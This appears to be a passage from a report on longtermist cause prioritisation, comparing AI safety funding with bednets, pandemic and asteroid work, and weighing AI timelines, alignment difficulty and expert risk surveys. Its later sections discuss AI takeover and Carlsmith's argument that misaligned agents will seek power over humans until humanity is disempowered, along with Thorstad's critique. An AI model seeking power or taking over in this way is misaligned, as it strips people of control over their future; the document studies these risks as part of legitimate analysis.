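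The 265 years includes the time humanity can expect to survive before the far future begins, which Kosonen's thesis places 100 years from now. AI safety needs an expected 182 years after that point, enough for 25 billion lives of 80 years each in a population of 11 billion. With a constant extinction risk of 0.377% a year, humanity can expect about 83 years within the first century (since it may not survive all of it) and 182 years afterwards, which adds up to 265. A forum *Summary* of the version she published as *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) repeats the 265 without explaining it.

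Both numbers are therefore right, but 265 years is an average over futures of very different lengths, so it doesn't require humanity to be certain of lasting that long. A yearly risk of 0.377% comes to about 31% per century, nearly twice Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century.

Kosonen concludes that longtermism survives even if people ignore space settlement and digital minds, but that conclusion depends heavily on AI. If humanity lasts another 87,000 years, the lower of the lifespans she considers, there will be 12 trillion future people. In that case, AI safety is the only one of the three causes she compares that beats bednets. Pandemic prevention would beat them only if there were about ten times as many future people, and asteroid detection only if there were about 7,000 times as many.

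### Minimal and expansive longtermism

So few causes pass that "longtermism" may not be a useful name for what is left. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal version, which they think the standard argument supports, from an expansive version that many longtermists seem to hold.

| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Perhaps only direct work on risks from technology | A very wide variety |
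| Decisions | A few, such as unrestricted giving and career choice | Nearly every decision that anyone makes |
| Resources | Perhaps less than 2% of world income | More, even if over half of world income already goes to the far future |

Greaves and Tarsney say that if reducing technological risks is the only way to make the far future much better, it is "equally true and more informative" to say that those risks are what matters most. They worry that the broader label makes hopeless projects look better by grouping them with a few very good ones. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts the costings above and only the smallest estimate of future lives should probably narrow the label again, from "technological risks" to "AI".

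In practice, many longtermists already focus mostly on AI. In a comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, MacAskill reports a survey he ran at a February 2026 meeting on existential security. Respondents ranked nine causes, six of which concerned AI. The top four were all AI causes, and biological risk came fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warns that they may not be typical even of those who attended.

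Others want to widen the list of interventions. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought, argues against the rule that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The main defence of that rule is that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or extremely good. If middling futures are likely too, people can do a lot of good by making them better. This supports the first row of the expansive column, but someone still has to find an intervention whose effects last.

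The argument for extending longtermism to everyday decisions is that many present choices affect the future. An expensive breakfast leaves you with less to save, which very slightly lowers economic growth, and a nutritious one makes you more productive at work. Growth surely makes some difference to the far future, and if enough is at stake, that difference might outweigh how much you enjoy the meal. Greaves and Tarsney find this suggestive but inconclusive, because it depends on whether the best longtermist projects beat near-term ones by a factor of ten or by many orders of magnitude. Without AI, on the smallest estimate, the best project in the table doesn't beat near-term ones at all, so it is hard to see how that project's remote connection to breakfast could matter.

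Thorstad thinks far-future effects outweigh nearer ones in relatively few decisions, partly because the effects of most actions wash out. *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, an EA Forum discussion of his work, offers the asteroid example as a counterexample. But that example applies only to people who can choose freely what to fund, such as donors, and not to a transport minister, who can't spend the roads budget on telescopes.

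How much the world should spend on reducing existential risk also depends on how much more good that spending does than the alternatives. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that each doubling of spending on existential risk achieves the same amount of good, that the world now spends 0.001% of its income on it, and that the only alternative is consumption. If an extra dollar currently does ten times as much good as giving that dollar to people in extreme poverty, the best level is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much, the best level is about 71%. On the smallest estimate, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 4,000. If cash transfers did as much good as bednets, that would put the best level at half of world income. Longtermism looks so demanding here because of the AI estimate, at least for people who leave out the larger futures.

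### Research, saving and institutions

Some longtermist options, such as the research into priorities already mentioned, don't target any particular catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill point out that because this research is an option, anyone who calls the far future intractable has to show both that nothing works now and that no amount of research would find something that does. This makes the case for longtermism harder to test, since a longtermist can always say that research hasn't found the good project yet.

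Another option is to invest the money and spend it later. A fund that earns 2% a year above inflation would be worth 52 times as much after 200 years. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a government seizes it or its managers abandon its purpose, the expected value is still about seven times the original gift. The fund could then wait for a chance to prevent a catastrophe or buy that era's equivalent of bednets. Either way, the benefit comes more than 100 years from now, so it counts as a far-future benefit without any appeal to AI or extinction.

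Greaves and Tarsney find it very plausible that extra long-term saving would do good at present, since so few donors do it. They mention the economist Philip Trammell's argument that most donors are impatient and therefore save too little from an impartial point of view. But a sevenfold gain is far from astronomical, and it disappears if saving a life costs seven times as much by the time the money is spent. That could easily happen as the world gets richer and the cheapest ways of saving lives run out.

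The case for improving institutions and moral values is harder to assess. If democracy and totalitarianism could each last indefinitely once established, promoting democracy now might have enormous value. Greaves and Tarsney object that huge numbers of talented people have tried to change institutions and values in conflicting directions for thousands of years, and that there is no obvious reason an improvement would last as extinction does. They are more positive about better long-range forecasting, which few people fund, but its value comes largely from helping to manage the risks already discussed.

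They also think space settlement is promising. The universe's expansion puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so starting earlier would permanently increase the number humanity could reach. This argument doesn't depend on AI, but it relies on the very large futures that sceptics distrust most.

### AI as a route to lasting safety

The asteroid and pandemic figures depend on humanity having a long future, even though they seem unrelated to AI. Such a future is unlikely unless the total risk from all causes becomes very low. If that risk stays at 20% per century, only about 50 billion future lives are at stake, and $1 billion spent on pandemics saves about 90 of them in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would save 250,000 people. Replacing the 1 in 22,000 pandemic risk with Ord's much higher estimate of 1 in 30 raises the pandemic figure to about 67,000, still only about a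 quarter of the bednet figure.

Removing AI risk lengthens humanity's expected future, but not quite enough for pandemic prevention to match bednets. Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves a risk of roughly 1 in 15 for the next century. If the risk stayed at that level in every later century, humanity could expect to last about 15 more centuries. With Ord's pandemic estimate, the same $1 billion would then save 200,000 lives, a fifth fewer than bednets. A cheaper or better-targeted programme could make up the difference, so someone who accepts his pandemic estimate can defend the work without assuming that the total risk will fall. With the 1 in 22,000 estimate, humanity would have to last about 1.4 million years for the spending to match bednets. That requires an average total risk below 1 in 14,000 per century, which is lower than Ord's estimate for natural risks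 alone.

Thorstad makes a related criticism of cost-effectiveness models in a paper on their "moral mathematics". According to a summary of the paper, he objects that the models treat interventions as reducing the cumulative risk over humanity's whole future, when they should treat them as reducing the risk in one century. Greaves and MacAskill count only pandemics in the next 100 years, but when they multiply by 10¹⁴ or more future lives, they still assume that later centuries go well.

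Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, calls AI the most commonly discussed way out of the time of perils. The idea is that an aligned AI would pose no threat itself and would deal with the other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise expects that superintelligent AI could reduce most other risks, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that humanity doesn't have to face the danger from superintelligence again every century, as it does with asteroids. If we survive its arrival, a benign system with no rivals might neutralise the other risks.

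Bernard breaks this part of the story into five premises:

- aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks
- it also stops anyone's misaligned AI
- it stays aligned indefinitely
- no malicious group ever gets control of it
- no unforeseen danger destroys humanity first

If each premise has a 75% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 24%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. The premises probably aren't independent, since a system that can prevent engineered plagues is more likely to be able to stop a rival AI. Bernard warns against taking such multiplication too seriously. He also doubts whether AI could nearly eliminate every risk rather than just lower it. Permanently preventing the release of a deadly virus might take more surveillance than people would accept, and new AI systems could speed up arms races. He thinks it reasonable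 to give a low probability to the full argument, which has 18 premises and includes assumptions about ethics and the quality of future lives.

Existential risk could also fall without AI. In the comments on Thorstad's EA Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one person argues that a larger and more widely scattered population is harder to wipe out, and that engineers have routinely cut failure rates in aircraft and computers by enormous factors. Another suggests that there may be only so many dangerous technologies to discover. These are sensible reasons to expect some decline. But the first commenter concedes that if any one person can destroy everybody, more people means more danger, and an aircraft doesn't have to withstand new weapons in every generation. Another commenter points out that risk might rise and fall repeatedly, which would be nearly as bad for the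 long-run argument as constant danger.

A donor who is sceptical about AI may therefore have to give up more than AI safety. Suppose the donor used to put a 1% chance on aligned AI ending the danger and leading to a future of 10¹⁸ lives. That chance alone is worth 10¹⁶ expected lives, enough to make pandemic prevention about 70 times as good as bednets even with the unfavourable costing. Now the donor decides that AI will never do this, and gives all other routes to the same future a combined chance of one in a million. Even if the facts about pandemics stay the same, pandemic prevention falls to less than a hundredth as good as bednets.

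MacAskill's comments on Hutchinson's post add another reason why the AI-free causes might be worth less than they seem. He thinks that if a biological catastrophe killed every human, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable. Partly for this reason, he puts the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at below 1%. If there is a 90% chance of a successor species arising, and its lives would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction does only a tenth as much good for the far future as it would if no successor could arise. This discount wouldn't apply in the same way to preventing an AI takeover, because MacAskill expects an AI that took power to spread through space itself, leaving no opening for a later species.

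The case for AI safety also depends least on AI making the world permanently safe, because AI safety work can be more cost-effective than bednets even if humanity lasts only a few more centuries. The cases for pandemic prevention and asteroid detection depend more on an aligned AI providing that permanent safety.

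## How the arrival date of transformative AI changes the conclusion

The risk *p* in the earlier calculations is the chance that transformative AI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%, for example, could be a 10% chance of arrival times a 1% chance of catastrophe after that. Arguments about "AI timelines" concern only the first chance.

### How unlikely arrival would have to be

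Suppose the chance of catastrophe given arrival is 1%, $1 billion of safety work would avert 1% of those catastrophes, and 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake. Each $100 then saves an expected 1,000 lives multiplied by the chance that transformative AI arrives within the next 100 years. Bednets save 0.025 lives for the same money, so AI safety work does more good unless the chance of arrival is below 1 in 40,000.

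The table shows the good done by AI safety spending as a multiple of the good done by spending on bednets. The third column assumes the AI safety spending is 10,000 times less effective. The last column assumes only 50 billion future lives are at stake, the expected number if existential risk stays at 20% per century.

| Chance of arrival within 100 years | Original inputs | Spending 10,000 times less effective | 50 billion future lives |
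|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1% | 400 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Chance needed to match bednets | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 |

With the original inputs, someone could go from near certainty that transformative AI is coming to giving it a 1% chance, and still rate AI safety hundreds of times above bednets. With the inputs in the other columns, the margin is much smaller, and a change of mind about arrival can reverse the ranking. So people who doubt that safety work achieves much, or that humanity has a long future, have more reason to care about AI forecasts than convinced longtermists do.

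Even people who expect AI to take a long time usually expect it within a century. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and five specialists gave 9%. AGI means AI that roughly matches people across most mental work. For 2100, the figures were 75% and 87%. The groups' estimates differed ninefold for 2030 but much less for 2100, and the comparison with bednets uses only the figure for the century.

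### Money that comes too soon or too late

The test varies only the chance of arrival. Its least realistic assumption is that *f*, the share of catastrophes that $1 billion would avert, stays fixed. If AI arrives next year, most of the money will be unspent or tied up in hurried projects. If it arrives in 2100, today's research may concern systems that nobody uses any more. The chance of catastrophe given arrival probably depends on the date as well, since a later arrival gives researchers more time to prepare.

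A more careful calculation would divide the century into periods and multiply three numbers for each: the chance that AI arrives in that period, the chance of catastrophe if it does, and the share of those catastrophes that the spending would avert. It would then add up the results.

This correction has little effect on the comparison with bednets. Suppose a donor gives a 65% chance to AI arriving too soon for new money to make a difference, and a 35% chance to it arriving later in the century. If the original inputs hold for the later arrivals, AI safety still does 14,000 times as much good as bednets. Short timelines would defeat the argument only if the donor were almost certain that it was already too late for new money to help, or if *f* were far lower for the later dates too.

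### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The best-known forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon come from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered this the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%.

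In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival roughly as the point when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, the group member with the shortest timelines gave only a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029.

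The main new evidence from Lifland and colleagues is a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under their most aggressive model. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months before.

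This evidence is striking, but both figures come from one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At the bottom of that range, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.2. If one report can move a forecast by more than a year, later evidence could move it back.

Other forecasters have shortened their timelines by less, or started from later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier that year, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defined loosely as AI that could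 take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He also cites Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a prominent supporter of long timelines.

| Forecaster | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
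| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

None of these thresholds quite matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which requires a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. A company might have a superhuman AI researcher while most people's lives carried on as before.

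Survey forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. When asked the similar question of when machines could take over every occupation, they gave the same chance for 2116, 69 years later. Both dates fall within the next 100 years, so either answer easily passes the test.

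### How good past forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Things the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

He predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. On a coding benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

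He also describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers with papers at top AI conferences, the most recent broad survey of the field. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a mathematics problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

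Earlier predictions had much the same fault. In 2021, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. That date had moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 by 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It. Gizmodo reported that a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel expected superintelligence much later than company leaders did. Todd is on the same panel, and most of the other members were less accurate than he was on both of his benchmarks.

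This record is a reason to distrust the later dates, but it doesn't confirm the earliest ones. Todd scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work, and progress on those doesn't automatically lead to a transformation. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

### The case for a slower transformation

Those economic figures fit the strongest current argument for long timelines, which doesn't require AI research to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a more capable system affects society only after a long chain of events. Companies have to build products, customers have to learn to trust them, and institutions have to reorganise around them. Each step takes time however capable the system is, so the full effects could take decades. Narayanan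 and Kapoor also think the risks, like the benefits, come from using AI rather than inventing it, which gives people many chances to intervene.

Slow adoption across the economy is a good reason not to infer an imminent industrial revolution from a benchmark score, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe. An AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise before it uses AI in its own research, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this step can happen within months. A system could therefore become dangerous inside the company before most of the economy had adopted it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether such a system could do lasting harm without broad access to the economy.

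Even long timelines have become fairly short. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that, before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years, while those with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30. Many people who had long timelines now give the dates that people with short timelines used to give.

### AI against other long-term risks

If the choice is between AI safety and pandemic prevention, the chance of arrival matters much more. Suppose that $1 billion would remove 1% of either risk and that both catastrophes would be equally bad. The 1% and the number of future lives then cancel out, and the money does more good if it is spent on the larger risk.

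With the earlier estimate of 1 in 22,000 for pandemics and a 1% chance of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives, AI comes first unless its chance of arriving is below about 1 in 220. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, pandemics come first even if AI is certain to arrive. If we keep Ord's estimate but raise the chance of catastrophe given arrival to 5%, the median in the survey that Greaves and MacAskill use, AI comes first only if its chance of arriving is above two-thirds. The tournament's forecasts for 2100, 75% and 87%, are above that threshold, but not by much.

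An early arrival also shortens the time in which other precautions are useful. Greaves and MacAskill count a century of protection from telescopes that detect asteroids. If superintelligent AI arrives in four years and either takes over the detection or destroys humanity, the telescopes provide about a twenty-fifth of that protection.

### Spending now or investing

Suppose a donor can fund AI safety now or invest the money for eight years, and that each dollar does equal good at either time as long as transformative AI hasn't arrived. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, the fund grows by a factor of about 1.5, so waiting is better only if the chance of transformative AI arriving in the meantime is below 32%. That threshold rises to 53% at a 10% return and 83% at a 25% return.

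The two higher rates come from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. That growth includes people and knowledge as well as money, and much of it came from spending on recruitment and training, so a donor can't get it by buying shares. Whether a donor who earns 5% should wait depends on the forecasts. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, which may leave time to wait. On the November forecasts from the AI Futures Project, waiting eight years would be a mistake.

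### Fast work and slow work

The date matters just as much to the choice between projects within AI safety. Two donors who forecast different dates might compare two $1 billion programmes, one that pays for immediate policy work and another that trains young researchers. The shares in the last two rows are invented.

| | Before 2028 | 2028 to 2040 | Later within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival, first donor | 50% | 35% | 15% |
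| Chance of arrival, second donor | 2% | 28% | 60% |
| Catastrophes averted by policy work | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophes averted by training | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Assuming a 1% chance of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives, and 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the first donor calculates that $100 saves 690 lives through policy work and 500 through training. The second donor's figures are 220 for policy work and 880 for training, so the first should fund policy work and the second training. But even the lowest of these figures is 8,800 times the number of lives $100 saves through bednets, so neither donor has a reason, based on their forecast, to switch to bednets.

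### Do short timelines give people more leverage?

People who work on AI safety sometimes argue that they should act as if transformative AI were coming soon, even if they doubt it. Their work would matter most in that case, because few others would have prepared and the danger would be greater. The January 2026 note from Forethought tests this argument by comparing scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines a strategy's "leverage" as the impact the strategy would have if a particular date turned out to be right, regardless of how likely that date is.

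The value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The note estimates that such a future would be 30–50% more valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55–90% more valuable than if it arrives in 2045. The main worry about the 2027 date is that a handful of people will seize extreme power during a very fast transition, while the main worry about 2045 is that authoritarian governments, especially China's, will control more of the future.

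So a person who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this. Funders probably couldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. By 2035 they could fund more organisations, and perhaps pay for AI systems to do safety research. Growth of 10–25% a year would also make the community's resources two to six times larger by then.

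Other work, such as preventing coups that use AI, would improve the future only if humanity avoids a takeover. That is more likely if AI comes later, according to the note, which therefore recommends focusing this work on cases where AI arrives more than ten years from now. On the other hand, today's systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, while a later generation might not be.

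The percentages are rough judgements, and they are small compared with the disagreement about dates. Someone who gives 2027 a 50% chance and 2035 a 10% chance should give the 2027 case five times as much weight, which matters far more than a 50% difference in the value of the future. Leverage matters most to people who think the dates are about equally likely.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

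Ord thinks most people should be in that position. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and he argues that nobody should be confident that their own camp is right. Individual forecasts also cover a wider range of dates than their headline numbers show. He describes a forecast Daniel Kokotajlo made, before the November update, of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Its median was 2030, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. A planner who considered only the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

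Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for an early arrival, since that is when they will be least ready. He worries that AI safety specialists may have made the opposite mistake, going beyond hedging against short timelines to betting on them. Founding a research field, completing a PhD or rising through a government department takes several years to produce results, but it can then multiply a person's impact many times over. For example, in 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, where more than 10,000 members now pledge part of their income to charity. He thinks it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone.

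One author used to think it was too late to write another book about existential risk, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in that time, the book has an 80% chance of being in time. For someone who puts the chance of arrival at 80%, the book's chance of being in time drops to 20%, so its expected value falls by three-quarters. This is a big loss for an author who could take a policy job instead, but an exceptional book might still be worth writing.

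If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035, the leading companies and the technology could also be different by then, and China might make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to rely less on today's politicians and companies, and to avoid predictions that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for a decade. Mowshowitz expects transformative AI much sooner but gives similar advice. He thinks a plan is equally bad whether it needs AI to arrive after 2027 or has no fallback for a later arrival.

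### If AI comes late or never

On the original inputs, someone would have to be extraordinarily confident that transformative AI will never arrive to prefer bednets to AI safety. They might think, for example, that machines can't do what human minds do. If they are right, all the money spent on AI safety is wasted. But if they give their theory a 1% chance of being wrong, and AI a 75% chance of arriving within a century in that case, AI safety still does 300 times as much good as bednets in expectation.

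A late arrival of transformative AI is easier to believe in than an early one, and it makes slow projects, investment and protection against other dangers more attractive. There would be many more decades in which a pandemic or an asteroid impact could happen, and nobody could count on an aligned AI to keep the world safe in the meantime.

Some longtermists argue that never developing advanced AI would be a catastrophe. They say that without it, humanity might never settle other stars, end scarcity or protect itself from every natural danger. Permanent stagnation might then be nearly as bad as extinction.

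Whether stagnation is almost as bad as extinction depends on how large a future AI would make possible. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, about 10¹⁴ future lives, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years without digital minds. A stagnant civilisation that survived that long could have just as many lives, though they might be poorer. If AI would instead lead to 10²⁴ lives, a stagnant civilisation with 10¹⁴ would have only one ten-billionth as many. People who distrust the larger estimates therefore have little reason to think that stagnation is almost as bad as extinction.

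The argument also applies to stopping forever, but most proposals are for a delay. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on course to align a superhuman AI researcher. A ten-year delay would use up 1/100,000 of a million-year future, so the lost time hardly matters by itself. The greater harm is ten more years of exposure to other dangers that aligned AI might have ended. Excluding the risk from AI, Ord's estimates imply an existential risk of roughly 1 in 15 per century, or about 0.7% per decade.

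On these figures, a ten-year delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.7 percentage points. That is about 70% of the risk if the chance of catastrophe given arrival is 1%, and 7% of it if the chance is 10%. Any chance that the delay becomes permanent increases the reduction required. For someone who considers stagnation as bad as extinction, a 1% chance of a permanent delay would add one percentage point.

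## How the difficulty of alignment changes the conclusion

If transformative AI arrives, the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how hard the AI is to align. A high chance of catastrophe is a reason to fund alignment research only if the research would lower that chance, and it can't if the problem is too hard to solve in time.

### Three possible worlds

Suppose transformative AI is coming, and one of three things is true:

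- alignment succeeds anyway, because of work that AI companies will do without further help
- alignment succeeds only if researchers put in more effort
- alignment fails whatever researchers do before developers build the systems

Suppose a donor can spend $1 billion on extra research or on a campaign to slow AI development. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the research has a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe if more effort would be enough, and otherwise makes no difference. If the catastrophe would otherwise happen, the campaign has a 0.3% chance of winning a delay that prevents it, whether or not more effort would be enough.

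| | Succeeds anyway | Needs more effort | Fails regardless | Chance that research averts catastrophe | Chance that the campaign does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 9% | 1% | 9 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Ben | 90% | 1% | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Clara | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| David | 20% | 1% | 79% | 1 in 10,000 | 24 in 10,000 |

Anna and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but Anna should fund research and Ben should fund the campaign. Clara puts the chance at 1% and David at 80%, but research is worth exactly the same to both. On these numbers, research is the better choice for anyone who thinks more effort would prevent catastrophe in over 30% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

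A ten-year delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers, which adds about 0.7 percentage points of risk by the earlier estimate. This lowers each figure in the last column by about 0.2 in 10,000, which hardly matters to Ben or David but cancels most of what Clara would gain from the campaign.

The four disagree only about which AI work to fund. None of them has a reason to switch to bednets. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake and $1 billion buys a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving them, each $100 saves 1,000 lives in expectation, 40,000 times as many as it would if spent on bednets.

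The real possibilities fall along a range of difficulty. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, shows this range with a graph borrowed from the researcher Chris Olah. Extra money helps solve the problem only where it is slightly too hard for the researchers who would have worked on it anyway. Research might also help in the worst case, by showing that alignment is failing while people can still stop. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, so even a 0.3% chance of success may be too generous.

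### Estimates of an AI catastrophe

The 5% median that Greaves and MacAskill cite comes from a survey published in 2018. AI Impacts, a research group, ran a much larger survey in 2023. It asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the spread of the answers.

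The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the newest forecasts, which a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In an earlier project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI.

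| Who answered | What counts as a catastrophe | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, at some point by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | Median 10% |
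| Concerned specialists, earlier project | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, earlier project | The same | 0.12% |

The panel's question is a poor substitute for one about existential catastrophe, because humanity would probably recover from losing 10% of its population, and an AI takeover that killed few people wouldn't count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower bar for catastrophe, where a loss of $100 billion is enough to qualify. The 272 experts in that study gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

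The researchers' median answer was 5% for three of the four versions of the question and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way inflates the answers. The similar results don't fully answer that objection, since all four versions raise the idea of extinction and might share the same bias. The spread of answers matters more than the exact median. Someone who gives every respondent's answer equal weight should use the mean, which is over three times the 5% median.

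Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which leaves open the possibility that a slowdown would work.

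Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert polls, so their agreement adds little evidence.

None of these estimates of the risk directly measures how much further research would reduce it. The two panel scenarios come closest to measuring the value of a slowdown. If moving from rapid to slow progress itself cut the risk from 10% to 2%, it would avert four-fifths of the catastrophes. Forecasters did say faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But progress might be slow because AI turned out to be less powerful than people expected, and a deliberate slowdown wouldn't reduce the risk in that way.

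### The dispute over power-seeking

One of the main arguments for a high estimate is that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
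3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad concentrates on claims 3 and 4. Their defenders usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it. He replies that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To cause a catastrophe, AI agents would have to value power so far above their other goals that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He calls this much stronger claim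 Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

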